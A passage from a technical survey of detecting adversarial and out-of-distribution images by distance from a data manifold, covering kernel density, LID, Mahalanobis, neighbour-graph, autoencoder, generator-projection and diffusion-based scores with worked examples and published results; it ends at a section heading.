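where φ(x) is the list of features in the last hidden layer, the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ with the predicted label, and b is the bandwidth. Each example contributes almost 1 to the sum if it is much closer than b, and almost nothing if it is several times further away.

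The bandwidth b acts much like k. When b is very small, the score depends almost entirely on the distance to the nearest example, so it is sensitive to gaps in the data. When b is very large, the score depends on the average squared distance to all the examples. For data on a circle of radius 1, that average is 2 from a point on the circle but only 1 from the centre, so the detector would score the empty centre as more normal than the data. Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the b that makes the training data most probable.

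They describe three places where an off-manifold adversarial example can sit:

- **Far from the manifold of the predicted class:** the density is low, so the score works well.
- **Near that manifold but far from the decision boundary:** the example lies in a pocket of the wrong class, where it is very hard to detect.
- **Near that manifold and near the boundary:** the density may look normal, but the classifier should be unsure of the label.

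To catch examples near the boundary, they also measured uncertainty. They ran each input through the network 50 times, randomly switching off some units each time, and measured how much the output varied.

Experiments by Feinman and colleagues also help separate the effect of an attack's confidence from that of its size. The basic iterative method takes repeated steps that raise the classifier's loss. One version stopped as soon as the label changed, while another continued well past that point. For each attacked image, they made a copy of the original with random noise of about the same size as the attack.

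| CIFAR-10 attack | Average length | Density lower than noisy copy's | Uncertainty higher than noisy copy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when the label changes | 0.48 | 76.8% | 83.3% |
| Continues past that point | 2.14 | 99.1% | 3.6% |

Inputs altered by the longer attack almost always had a lower density than inputs with noise of the same size, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain why they stood out. This supports the link that Jha and colleagues found, although the distances here are between features. The longer attack also made the classifier very confident in the wrong label, so the uncertainty measure failed on the inputs that density detected best.

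A detector combining both measures had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, with noisy images counted as normal. The attacks in these 2017 tests weren't designed to evade the detector, which had been trained on examples of the same attacks.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) scored an input by how the distances to its neighbours are spread out. Their score, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), is the maximum-likelihood estimate of dimension d̂(x) given earlier, computed for a single input from the distances to its k nearest normal examples.

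An input far from the manifold sees all its neighbours at nearly the same distance, which is also what happens in a space of high dimension. For example, suppose the data are points spaced 1 apart along a straight line, and an input sits directly above the midpoint between two of them. With k = 4, its score rises with its height above the line:

| Height | Distances to the four neighbours | LID |
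|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.71, 0.71, 1.58, 1.58 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.12, 1.12, 1.80, 1.80 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.04, 3.04, 3.35, 3.35 | 15.3 |

The score barely changes until an input's height above the manifold is comparable to the gap between neighbouring data points. On a high-dimensional manifold these gaps are large, so small departures from it are hard to detect.

The score is also noisy, because it comes from one neighbourhood instead of an average over many. Even if the data fill a flat patch evenly, an estimate from 20 neighbours typically varies by about a quarter from place to place. Ordinary camera noise can also raise the score, as it raised the dimension estimates of Rueff and colleagues.

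### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of the data, relative to how widely the data spread in each direction. Its square is

s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the input's list of features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the normal examples. This is the same as taking the input's distance from the mean along each principal component, squaring it, dividing by the variance of that component, and adding up the results.

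With the three neighbours in the plane, the input at (2.4, 2.5) scores 0.4²/0.67 + 0.5²/0.02, or about 12.7, almost all of it from the vertical direction. The input at (10, 2), which the flat patch missed completely, scores 8²/0.67, or about 96. The Mahalanobis distance penalises departures in every direction, so it doesn't require choosing d.

Most detectors compute one mean for each class instead of one for each neighbourhood, and use the distance to the closest class. This takes much less memory and computation than storing and searching all the examples, but it models each class as an ellipsoid. If a class formed a circle, its mean would be at the empty centre, and an input there would score zero. The method therefore suits a feature space where each class forms a compact cluster.

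In high dimensions, the covariance matrix is hard to estimate. With 512 features, it has 131,328 separate entries and can't be inverted unless there are more than 512 examples. The score divides by the variance in each direction, so directions with very small variances affect it most, and relative errors in those variances can distort it most. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by using one covariance matrix for all classes.

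Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, instead gave each class its own matrix with some shared structure. They also reduced the number of features by random projection and left out training data that looked contaminated. Their method matched or beat earlier ones in simpler tests of attacks on the classifier, such as single-step attacks on CIFAR-10. It did worse than the standard Mahalanobis detector against harder attacks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The researchers suspect the covariance estimates became unstable.

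### Neighbours' labels and neighbourhood graphs

The labels of the neighbours provide information that distances alone don't. The deep k-nearest-neighbours detector finds an input's nearest training examples in each layer of a network, and checks whether their labels agree with the network's final answer. A simple version of the score counts the disagreements:

s(x) = the number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label differs from the predicted one.

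Suppose a network labels an altered image of a dog as a cat, and we look up the image's ten nearest neighbours in each of three layers. If eight are dogs in the first layer, five in the second and one in the third, and the rest are cats, the score is 14 out of a possible 30. The attack has moved the image among the cats by the last layer, but most of its neighbours in the earlier layers are still dogs.

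Unlike a distance score, this score can catch an unwanted input that lies exactly on the manifold. A handwritten 8 that a classifier misclassifies may still have mostly 8s around it. The neighbours act as a second classifier, and the detector flags inputs on which the two disagree. It misses an unwanted input when both make the same mistake, and it gives false alarms when an ordinary input lies between two classes.

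*MANDA* (2021) applies a similar idea to network intrusion detection systems. It compares the class suggested by the manifold with the classifier's label, and checks how stable the label is under small changes to the input. If an attacker disguises malicious traffic with as small a change as possible, the class comparison can detect it because it is still close to other malicious traffic, and the stability check can detect it because it is only just across the decision boundary.

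A list of neighbours still leaves out how they relate to each other. Four neighbours at distance 1 from an input might form one tight cluster, or two pairs on opposite sides of the input. The distances are the same, but in the second case the input lies in a gap. *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, 2021) represents such differences with a graph that links an input to its neighbours, and those neighbours to their own neighbours. The graph describes more of the local shape of the data than a list, but building it requires more choices about which points to link.

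### Comparisons from 2026

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compared four of these scores using image features from the same CLIP model. The attacker knew each detector and tried to evade it while fooling the classifier. The attacks were PGD; the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which balances a small change against a confident error; and a "flow" attack, which bends the image by shifting its pixels. The table gives the AUROC.

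| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-10, flow | CIFAR-10, mean | STL-10, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.632 | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.640 | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Kernel density | 0.728 | 0.687 | 0.651 | 0.689 | 0.752 |
| LID | 0.684 | 0.668 | 0.617 | 0.656 | 0.648 |
| Response profile | 0.824 | 0.786 | 0.769 | 0.793 | 0.838 |

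The means for nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density differ by at most 0.02 on either data set, and their order changes between the two, so these results give little reason to prefer any of the three over the others. LID came last in every column of the table, as one might expect from a noisy estimate.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector, the response profile, compares an image with a fixed set of text descriptions, summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, and passes them to a small network trained on clean and attacked images. Two of the numbers are Mahalanobis distances, so the method builds on the older score. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.99 against PGD attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

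The older scores are much faster than the full response profile. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour detector took 6.0 milliseconds per image and a Mahalanobis detector took 6.1, including the time to run CLIP. The full response profile took 29.3 milliseconds, mainly because it runs CLIP on four versions of each image.

When the attacker doesn't know about the detector, results still depend heavily on the classifier and on how the builder tunes the score. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested the Mahalanobis detector on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, using attacks aimed only at the classifier. They tuned one version separately for each attack and built the other without using any knowledge of the attack. The table gives the AUROC averaged over six or seven attacks.

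| Classifier | PGD, tuned | PGD, not tuned | CW, tuned | CW, not tuned | Average, tuned | Average, not tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.999 | 0.829 | 0.553 | 0.547 | 0.770 | 0.672 |
| ResNet34 | 0.915 | 0.131 | 0.710 | 0.386 | 0.789 | 0.389 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.619 | 0.606 | 0.638 | 0.471 | 0.637 | 0.550 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.746 | 0.598 | 0.889 | 0.834 |

Without tuning, the AUROC for PGD on ResNet34 fell from 0.915 to 0.131, so the detector ranked attacked images as more normal than clean ones. The tuned and untuned versions perform identically against the single-step attack FGSM for every classifier, which suggests that the untuned version used settings chosen for FGSM. The Mahalanobis detector usually combines distances from several layers, and weights that suit one attack can be wrong for another.

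Krakover and colleagues' own detector compares CLIP's features with phrases such as "An image with noise". It averaged between 0.85 and 0.93 on the same four classifiers and was weakest against CW and DeepFool, a similar attack. The changes these attacks make tend to follow the edges in an image and look less like noise.

Nearest neighbours can do much better when the representation suits the task. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for PGD, 0.97 for AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks), 0.89 for Square (which needs no access to the network's gradients) and 0.88 for FGSM, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In their standard forms, these attacks target only the classifier. On radiological images, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis detector handled typical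 attacks of this kind well but gave more false alarms than a method based on adding noise. The paper also warns that the detector remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it.

The response-profile tests by Vashagh and Razavi-Far and by Krakover and colleagues compare attacked images only with clean ones, whereas Feinman and colleagues also counted noisy images as normal. The newer results therefore don't show how often these detectors would flag a harmless but grainy photograph.

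## Building the score with autoencoders and generators

A detector can use a network trained to produce normal examples instead of storing them. The network's possible outputs form a surface that serves as the fitted manifold, and the score is the distance from an input to a point on that surface.

### How an autoencoder represents a manifold

An autoencoder consists of an encoder e, which compresses an input x to a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder g, which turns that vector into an output the same size as x. Training adjusts both so that g(e(x)) is close to x for normal examples. If the latent vector has k numbers and the decoder is smooth, the surface of possible outputs has at most k dimensions.

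The score is the reconstruction error,

s(x) = ‖x − g(e(x))‖.

Because g(e(x)) lies on the decoder's surface, the error is never less than the distance from x to that surface. It is larger if the encoder maps x to a point other than the nearest one. The error can be smaller than the distance from x to the true manifold, because the surface may extend into regions without data.

### When the error overstates the distance

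Suppose the data lie on the upper half of the unit circle. The encoder keeps only an input's horizontal coordinate u, and the decoder returns (u, √(1 − u²)). This autoencoder reproduces every normal input exactly. The input (0.99, 0.3) lies about 0.034 from the half-circle, but its reconstruction is (0.99, 0.14), so its error is 0.16. An input the same distance above the top of the half-circle would have an error of only 0.034. A single error threshold would therefore allow more noise in some places than in others.

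Training on normal examples alone does not teach the encoder to map other inputs to the nearest point on the manifold. A denoising autoencoder reduces this problem. It is trained to recover each normal example from a noisy copy, so the encoder learns to undo small departures from the manifold.

The error can also be large for normal inputs if the latent space has the wrong shape. Suppose a continuous encoder maps each point on the unit circle to a single number. Moving halfway round the circle reverses the sign of the difference between a point's number and that of the opposite point, so some pair of opposite points must have the same number. The decoder returns one output for both. Since the points are 2 apart, that output is at least 1 away from one of them, and more training data can't change this. *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection* (Coomans, Nimier-David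 and colleagues, 2026) credits Batson and colleagues (2021) with showing that such mismatches make anomaly detectors reconstruct normal inputs badly.

### When the error understates the distance

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) studies anomalies that autoencoders reconstruct well. Suppose the normal inputs are points (a, a) with a between 0 and 1. A linear autoencoder with one latent number learns the entire diagonal line, so it reproduces (100, 100) exactly and gives it a score of zero. The paper shows that this happens with any fully trained linear autoencoder, because one with k latent numbers projects inputs onto the flat space spanned by the data's first k principal components. That space extends indefinitely, like a flat patch fitted to neighbours.

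They also show that a simple non-linear autoencoder can learn the same solution on the diagonal. In their experiments on more complex tabular data and on images, non-linear autoencoders still reproduced some inputs far from the normal ones.

Checking the latent vector would catch (100, 100), because its latent number is far outside the normal range. But this check can miss an anomaly between two clusters of normal inputs, because the surface may cross the gap and give the anomaly ordinary latent numbers. Bouman and Heskes conclude that distances and densities in the latent space don't always solve the problem.

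A wide latent vector can worsen the problem by giving the autoencoder enough room to copy any input. Narrowing the vector prevents copying but doesn't stop the surface from extending beyond the data. Another remedy is to add a memory module to the network. According to Bouman and Heskes, the module limits the reconstruction of anomalies but makes reconstruction much worse overall.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) uses autoencoders to detect adversarial images and to repair them. The autoencoders learn only from normal images, and the classifier stays unchanged.

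One kind of detector flags an image if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Meng set the threshold as low as possible while keeping false positives on held-out normal images below a chosen rate, which was 0.1% for each of the two detectors used on MNIST.

Small attacks barely change the reconstruction error, so on CIFAR-10 MagNet also compares the classifier's outputs before and after reconstruction. If P and Q are the two lists of class probabilities and A is their average, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

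½ Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Aᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Aᵢ).

One score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the probabilities a classifier gives an image and those it gives the image's reconstruction. It is zero if the probabilities are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". If reconstruction changes them to 0.85 and 0.15, the score is about 0.003. If it changes them to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is about 0.28.

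When a classifier is very confident, its probabilities for an input and for the reconstruction can be nearly identical even if its raw outputs differ. For example, if the raw output for "cat" exceeds the one for "dog" by 20 before reconstruction and by 8 after it, both probabilities for "cat" are above 99.9%. MagNet therefore divides the raw outputs by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the probabilities become 88% and 69%. Meng used detectors with temperatures of 10 and 40 because lower temperatures work better against low-confidence attacks and higher ones work better against high-confidence attacks.

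This comparison can catch an attack much smaller than the reconstruction error if reconstruction removes the crafted change and preserves what determines the true label. The condition δ > σ + 2h doesn't apply, because the score measures a change in the classifier's output instead of a distance. However, the score can give false alarms for normal images near a decision boundary.

If no detector flags an image, an autoencoder called the reformer reconstructs it, and the classifier labels the reconstruction. The table gives the percentage of images that MagNet handled correctly. An attacked image counts as correct if a detector flagged it or the classifier labeled its reconstruction correctly.

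| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.1 | 90.6 | 86.8 |
| DeepFool | 19.1 | 99.4 | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| CW, limiting total length | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| CW, limiting the largest change | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| CW, limiting the number of pixels | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the reformer repaired most low-confidence attacks, and the detectors caught most high-confidence ones. Performance dipped at intermediate confidence levels, where the changes were too large to repair reliably but still hard to detect. With the length-limited CW attack, performance stayed above 80% at every confidence level Meng tried.

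These autoencoders hardly restrict the dimension of the fitted surface. The narrowest layer of either MNIST autoencoder has 588 numbers for a 784-pixel image, while nearest-neighbour estimates of the digit 1's dimension were about 8 to 13. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder has no compressing layer. Each of its output pixels depends only on a 7 by 7 patch of the input, so it can smooth out fine noise but can't detect whether the whole image resembles the training data. MagNet's results are therefore better evidence for smoothing an image and comparing labels than for measuring distance from a low-dimensional manifold.

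The attacks in the table targeted only the classifier. When Meng removed the detectors and built attacks against both the classifier and the reformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about zero. Choosing the reformer at random from eight autoencoders raised it to about 81%, as expected if an attack always succeeds against the autoencoder it was built for and usually fails against the other seven. Meng didn't test an attack built against all eight at once. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) describe such detectors as heuristics with no guarantee of when they will work.

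### Searching for the nearest output

An encoder chooses the latent vector in a single pass. A detector can instead search for the best one, using only a generator G that turns latent vectors into inputs. Two teams proposed this independently: Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, who called it invert-and-classify, and Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*. The method looks for

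z* = the latent vector z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²,

and then classifies G(z*) in place of x. The remaining distance ‖G(z*) − x‖ can serve as a detection score. If the search succeeds, this is exactly the distance from x to the generator's surface.

No formula gives z*, so the search starts from a random latent vector and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the distance. It can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small step increases the distance even though a closer output exists elsewhere. Defense-GAN therefore takes L steps from each of R random starting points. With L = 200 and R = 10, it takes 2,000 steps per image, and each step runs the generator forwards and backwards. The searches by Ilyas and colleagues typically took more than 2,000 steps.

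The number of starting points had a very strong effect on both accuracy and detection. Taking more steps made the projection more exact and improved accuracy on normal images, but beyond a certain point it reduced accuracy on attacked images because the search began to reproduce part of the attack.

Samangouei and colleagues found that the score detected large changes well, but small ones were hard to detect at a low false-positive rate. In most of their MNIST tests, the attack could change each pixel by 0.3, which allows a change with a total length of up to 8.4. Unrestricted attacks by Shamir and colleagues succeeded on MNIST with changes of average length 1.01. Against the large changes crafted on a substitute network, Defense-GAN classified 88% to 94% of the digits correctly, compared with 46% to 76% for MagNet. Defense-GAN classified only 37% to 61% of clothing pictures correctly, though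 changes this large also make the clothing hard for people to recognise.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on a network that classified photographs of celebrities by gender. The method raised accuracy against a CW attack from 0% to 77%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 97% to 84%. The nearest output evidently often lacked details the classifier needed.

For ImageNet, where good generators were hard to train, they adjusted the weights of an untrained network until its output resembled the input, and stopped before the output also reproduced the attack. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 71% to 52%, or to 35% when they stopped earlier, as stronger attacks required.

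Projection also can't correct an error that lies on the generator's surface. Ilyas and colleagues searched for pairs of latent vectors that gave nearly identical faces but very different classifications. Of the pairs that were close enough, 57% received different labels, though many of the faces were ambiguous even to people. Retraining the classifier on such pairs reduced that share to 22%.

### Why a generator joins separate classes

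Many generators draw latent vectors from a single Gaussian distribution, which covers a connected space, so a continuous generator's outputs can't form separate pieces. If such a generator produces both trousers and shoes, it must also produce a continuous series of images from one to the other. If the two classes lie on separate pieces of the data manifold, as the experiments of Brown and colleagues suggest, some of these images lie in the gap between those pieces.

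The two-moons data set shows how this affects a detector. It consists of two interlocking half-circles in the plane:

- upper moon: (cos θ, sin θ)
- lower moon: (1 − cos θ, ½ − sin θ)

with θ running from 0 to π. The moons are 0.5 apart at their closest, for example at (0, 1) and (0, 0.5).

Any connected surface that covers both moons must contain a point equally far from each, and that point is at least 0.25 from both. The Hausdorff distance h is therefore at least 0.25, however long the generator trains. The condition δ > σ + 2h then guarantees detection only for unwanted inputs more than 0.5 + σ from the moons. With a perfect fit, a threshold of 0.1 would catch an input 0.25 from both moons, but that input scores zero if it lies on the part of the surface connecting them.

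### The theorem about separate pieces

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, extend this argument to noisy data. With Gaussian noise, an input can fall anywhere, so the set of possible inputs has no gaps. They therefore look at the density superlevel set, which contains the points where the data's probability density p is at least λ*:

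L = {x : p(x) ≥ λ*}.

Their first theorem gives a separation condition under which L keeps the classes apart. It uses these quantities:

- **r and λ:** the density of the noise is at least λ everywhere within a distance r of the noise-free input.
- **ω:** at least a share ω of the noise-free data lies within r of every point on the manifold.
- **ρ:** the density of the noise is below λ* everywhere further than ρ from the noise-free input.

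If λ* is at most ωλ and any two classes are more than 2ρ apart, then L contains the whole manifold and no connected piece of L contains more than one class.

To see why, take a point on the manifold. At least a fraction ω of the noise-free data lies within r of it, and the noise around each of those inputs has density at least λ at that point, so p is at least ωλ there. At a point further than ρ from the manifold, the noise around every input has density below λ*, so p is also below λ*. L therefore lies inside tubes of radius ρ around the classes, and these tubes don't touch if the classes are more than 2ρ apart.

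For the two moons, Jang and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate. The noise density at distance r from the noise-free input is 63.7 × exp(−r²/0.005), so with r = 0.05, λ is 38.6. Data are sparsest near the tip of a moon, where only a length of 0.05, out of the moons' total of 2π, lies within a distance of 0.05. This makes ω about 0.008, so λ* can be 0.31, which gives a ρ of about 0.16. The classes need to be more than 2ρ apart, or about 0.33. They are 0.5 apart, so the condition holds. If the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.08, 2ρ would reach 0.5 and the condition would begin to fail.

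The second theorem concerns a continuous generator that draws its latent vectors from a mixture of n Gaussians. It states that if the data manifold has more than n pieces, the superlevel sets of the data and of the generator's outputs have different numbers of pieces. Jang and colleagues argue that the latent superlevel set has at most n pieces and that a continuous function can't split any of them, while the data's superlevel set has more than n. It would follow that the generator produces some points with density at least λ* where the data's density is lower, and these are the false points that join the classes.

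### What holds despite gaps in the proof

The proof assumes that the generator maps the latent superlevel set onto the outputs' superlevel set, but a generator can lower the density by stretching the latent space. Suppose latent numbers come from a standard Gaussian, and the generator stretches the interval from −0.01 to 0.01 to cover −1 to 1 and moves all other numbers outward. The generator is continuous, but the output density between −1 and 1 is only about 0.004. With λ* = 0.01, the outputs' superlevel set has two pieces, although the latent one has only one.

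The number of latent pieces can also be wrong. If two long, narrow Gaussians overlap at their ends to form an L, their combined density can have a third peak at the corner.

A continuous generator with a connected latent space that produces inputs from separate pieces also produces false points in the gaps between them. A steep generator only makes these points rarer. Suppose two equally common classes are a distance w apart and the generator multiplies distances by at most K. When w/K is small, at least about 0.4w/K of the generator's outputs fall in the gap. For the two moons and K = 10, this lower bound is 2%.

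Making the false points rare doesn't protect invert-and-classify, because the search looks for the nearest output, however improbable. Penalising improbable latent vectors may not help either, because in the stretching example the false points come from latent numbers near zero, which are the most probable.

### Experiments with matched latent distributions

Jang and colleagues trained generators on the two moons, three spirals and two concentric circles. Their class-ignorant generators had one fewer Gaussian than there were classes. Their class-aware generators had one Gaussian per class, and training used the labels to match each class to its own Gaussian. In plots of the superlevel sets, the class-ignorant generators joined classes, while the class-aware ones generally kept them apart.

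The researchers then moved points a distance of 0.2 off each manifold in a normal direction and applied invert-and-classify. The table gives the average distance between the result and the original point, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Data | Class-ignorant | Class-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.647 (0.666) | 0.148 (0.208) |
| Spirals | 1.523 (1.338) | 0.443 (0.440) |
| Circles | 0.699 (0.491) | 0.180 (0.259) |

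Class-aware generators reduced the average error by roughly three-quarters. But if the errors are on the same scale as the original shift, leaving the points where they were would have given an error of only 0.2. Compared with that, the class-ignorant projection increased the error on all three data sets, and the class-aware one reduced it slightly on two.

The improvement also has more than one cause. The class-aware method searches separately from a starting point in each class, so it is less likely to get stuck on the wrong moon. In a later test, Jang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of starting points and used each method to repair a poorly trained classifier. The class-aware version still gave decision boundaries closer to the ideal, but the researchers judged this only from plots.

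These experiments test purification, not detection by distance. The generators are reversible and use two latent numbers for each point in the plane, so every input has a latent vector that reproduces it exactly. Jang and colleagues penalized latent vectors with low density so that the search would not simply return the input.

The right number of Gaussians doesn't guarantee a good fit. When the researchers placed two Gaussians side by side instead of one above the other, the class-aware generator still joined the two moons. On the concentric circles, it separated the classes but didn't reproduce the hole in each ring, because a reversible continuous function can't turn a solid blob into a ring.

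### Using several charts

The class-aware method needs labels, and a single class may have several pieces. Coomans and colleagues instead train several autoencoders together without labels. Each acts as a chart that covers part of the data. The method assigns an input mainly to the charts whose encoders place it near the centre of their latent space with high certainty. On MNIST and pictures of clothing, a chart typically covered one class or a pair of related classes.

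Neighbouring charts can overlap, so together they can cover a circle or a sphere, which a single chart would have to tear or distort. Coomans and colleagues also find where charts overlap and learn how to move between them, so they can blend two images while staying close to the data.

They evaluated the quality of generated and blended images, not anomaly detection. A builder could try scoring each input by its smallest reconstruction error over all the charts, which requires running every autoencoder on each input. This should reduce errors caused by tears and by bridges between charts. However, each chart still has a connected latent space, so a chart that covers two separate classes can produce false points between them. Each decoder can also still extend beyond its part of the data.

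## Building the score with density and diffusion models

A density model assigns every possible input a probability density, which should be high near the training data and low elsewhere. The obvious score is the negative log-likelihood, s(x) = −ln p(x), where p is the learned density. This score can fail badly, because many density models give simple unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than images like those in their training data. Diffusion models, which learn a density by removing noise, provide other scores, including an estimate of distance from the manifold.

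### The likelihood paradox

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured this failure in normalizing flows, which are reversible networks that turn random latent vectors into images. Each image comes from exactly one latent vector, so its density can be computed from that vector's density and how much the network stretches the space around it.

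A flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of 0.063 for detecting SVHN house numbers. In about 94% of pairs, it gave the house number a higher likelihood than the photograph. A flow trained on clothing had an AUROC of 0.073 for detecting handwritten digits. The reverse tasks were easy, with an AUROC of 0.987 for detecting photographs after training on house numbers and 1.000 for detecting clothing after training on digits.

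The flows assign high likelihood to images that they never generate. For example, the flow trained on clothing generates only clothing, yet it assigns a higher likelihood to digits than to the images it generates.

Kamkari and colleagues explain the paradox by distinguishing density from probability. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a very thin region can be extremely dense and still almost never produce a sample. They illustrate this with two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. Suppose a model puts 99% of its probability in a flat cloud with widths 1, 1 and 0.001, and the other 1% in a distant needle with widths 1, 0.001 and 0.001. The density at the centre of each cloud is its share of the probability divided by (2π)^(3/2), or 15.75, and by the three widths:

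- flat cloud: 0.99 / (15.75 × 1 × 1 × 0.001) ≈ 63
- needle: 0.01 / (15.75 × 1 × 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 635

The centre of the needle is ten times as dense as the main cloud, even though only one sample in a hundred comes from it. The effect grows quickly with the difference in dimension. If the clouds differed by ten dimensions and the wide directions were ten times as wide as the narrow ones, a cloud with a billionth of the probability could still be ten times as dense as the main one.

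This explains why the paradox affects only simple unfamiliar images. If a model gave high density to a region with more dimensions than the training data, that region would have a large volume, and the model would often generate images from it. The geometry doesn't explain why a model trained on photographs gives high density to a thin region containing images of house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that the networks respond to fine local patterns that many kinds of images share.

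### Thresholds on likelihood and dimension

Kamkari and colleagues' detector uses two thresholds. It flags an input if its likelihood is too low, or if the model's learned manifold has too few dimensions around the input.

The researchers use the model to estimate the dimension, because nearest-neighbour estimates don't work for an unfamiliar input, which has no training data around it. For a flow, they count the latent directions that noticeably change the image. For a diffusion model, they make many slightly noisy copies of the input and record the direction in which the model would move each copy to remove the noise. These directions are perpendicular to the manifold, so the number of independent ones is D − d. Both methods need a cutoff below which a change counts as zero, and the researchers choose it using only the training data.

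The table gives the AUROC for likelihood alone and for the two thresholds together. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
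| Digits | Clothing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The large gains on simple unfamiliar images support the geometric explanation. However, the figures for two thresholds are optimistic, because at each false-positive rate Kamkari and colleagues used the pair of thresholds that caught the most unfamiliar images. A builder without examples of those images can't find that pair. Choosing the pair this way also means that adding the second threshold can never lower the AUROC, because one can always set it so low that it has no effect.

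### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

Like a denoising autoencoder, a diffusion model learns to recover each normal image x from a noisy copy, but at many noise levels. The noisy copy is y = x + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise and σ is the noise level. Training adjusts a network f to minimize the squared distance between f(y) and x.

The network can't recover x exactly, because many clean images could have produced the same y. The expected squared error is smallest when f(y) is the average of those clean images, weighted by how probable each one is given y.

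This average is closely related to the density of noisy images, p_σ. Apart from a constant, p_σ(y) is the average of exp(−‖y − x‖²/2σ²) over all clean images x. The gradient of each of these terms with respect to y is the term itself times (x − y)/σ². Dividing the gradient of p_σ by p_σ therefore gives the weighted average of (x − y)/σ²:

∇ ln p_σ(y) = (f(y) − y) / σ²,

or, rearranged,

f(y) = y + σ² ∇ ln p_σ(y).

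*Optimal Denoising in Score-Based Generative Models* (Beyler and Bach, 2025) calls this Tweedie's formula. Researchers usually call the gradient ∇ ln p_σ the "score function", but it is a list of D numbers, not a detector's score.

### Why denoising approximates projection

Suppose the clean images lie on a smooth manifold M, a noisy input y lies at distance r from it, and σ is small. Close to the projection of y, the manifold is almost flat. By Pythagoras' theorem, a point of M at distance t from the projection has a squared distance of r² + t² from y, so its weight in the average is

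exp(−r²/2σ²) × exp(−t²/2σ²).

The first factor is the same for every point and cancels out. The second is symmetric around the projection, so if the data are evenly spread nearby, the average is the projection itself. The change that the denoiser makes then gives the distance:

‖y − f(y)‖ = σ² ‖∇ ln p_σ(y)‖ ≈ dist(y, M).

Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Landing with the Score*, prove that the best denoiser approaches projection onto the manifold as the noise level σ shrinks. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) adds that the noise must be small compared with the manifold's reach. With more noise, the gradient reflects only a coarse, piecewise-flat approximation of the manifold, according to *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026).

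For data spread evenly around the unit circle, one can compute the best denoiser exactly. The table shows how far it moves three inputs.

| Noise level σ | Input on the circle | Input 0.1 outside it | Centre of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0 |
| True distance | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

With σ = 0.1, the first two distances are nearly right. With σ = 0.5, the denoiser averages over a long arc, which pulls its output inside the circle. For the input at the centre, the denoiser averages over the whole circle and returns the centre unchanged, so the input furthest from the circle scores zero at both noise levels.

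### Reading the dimension from the denoiser

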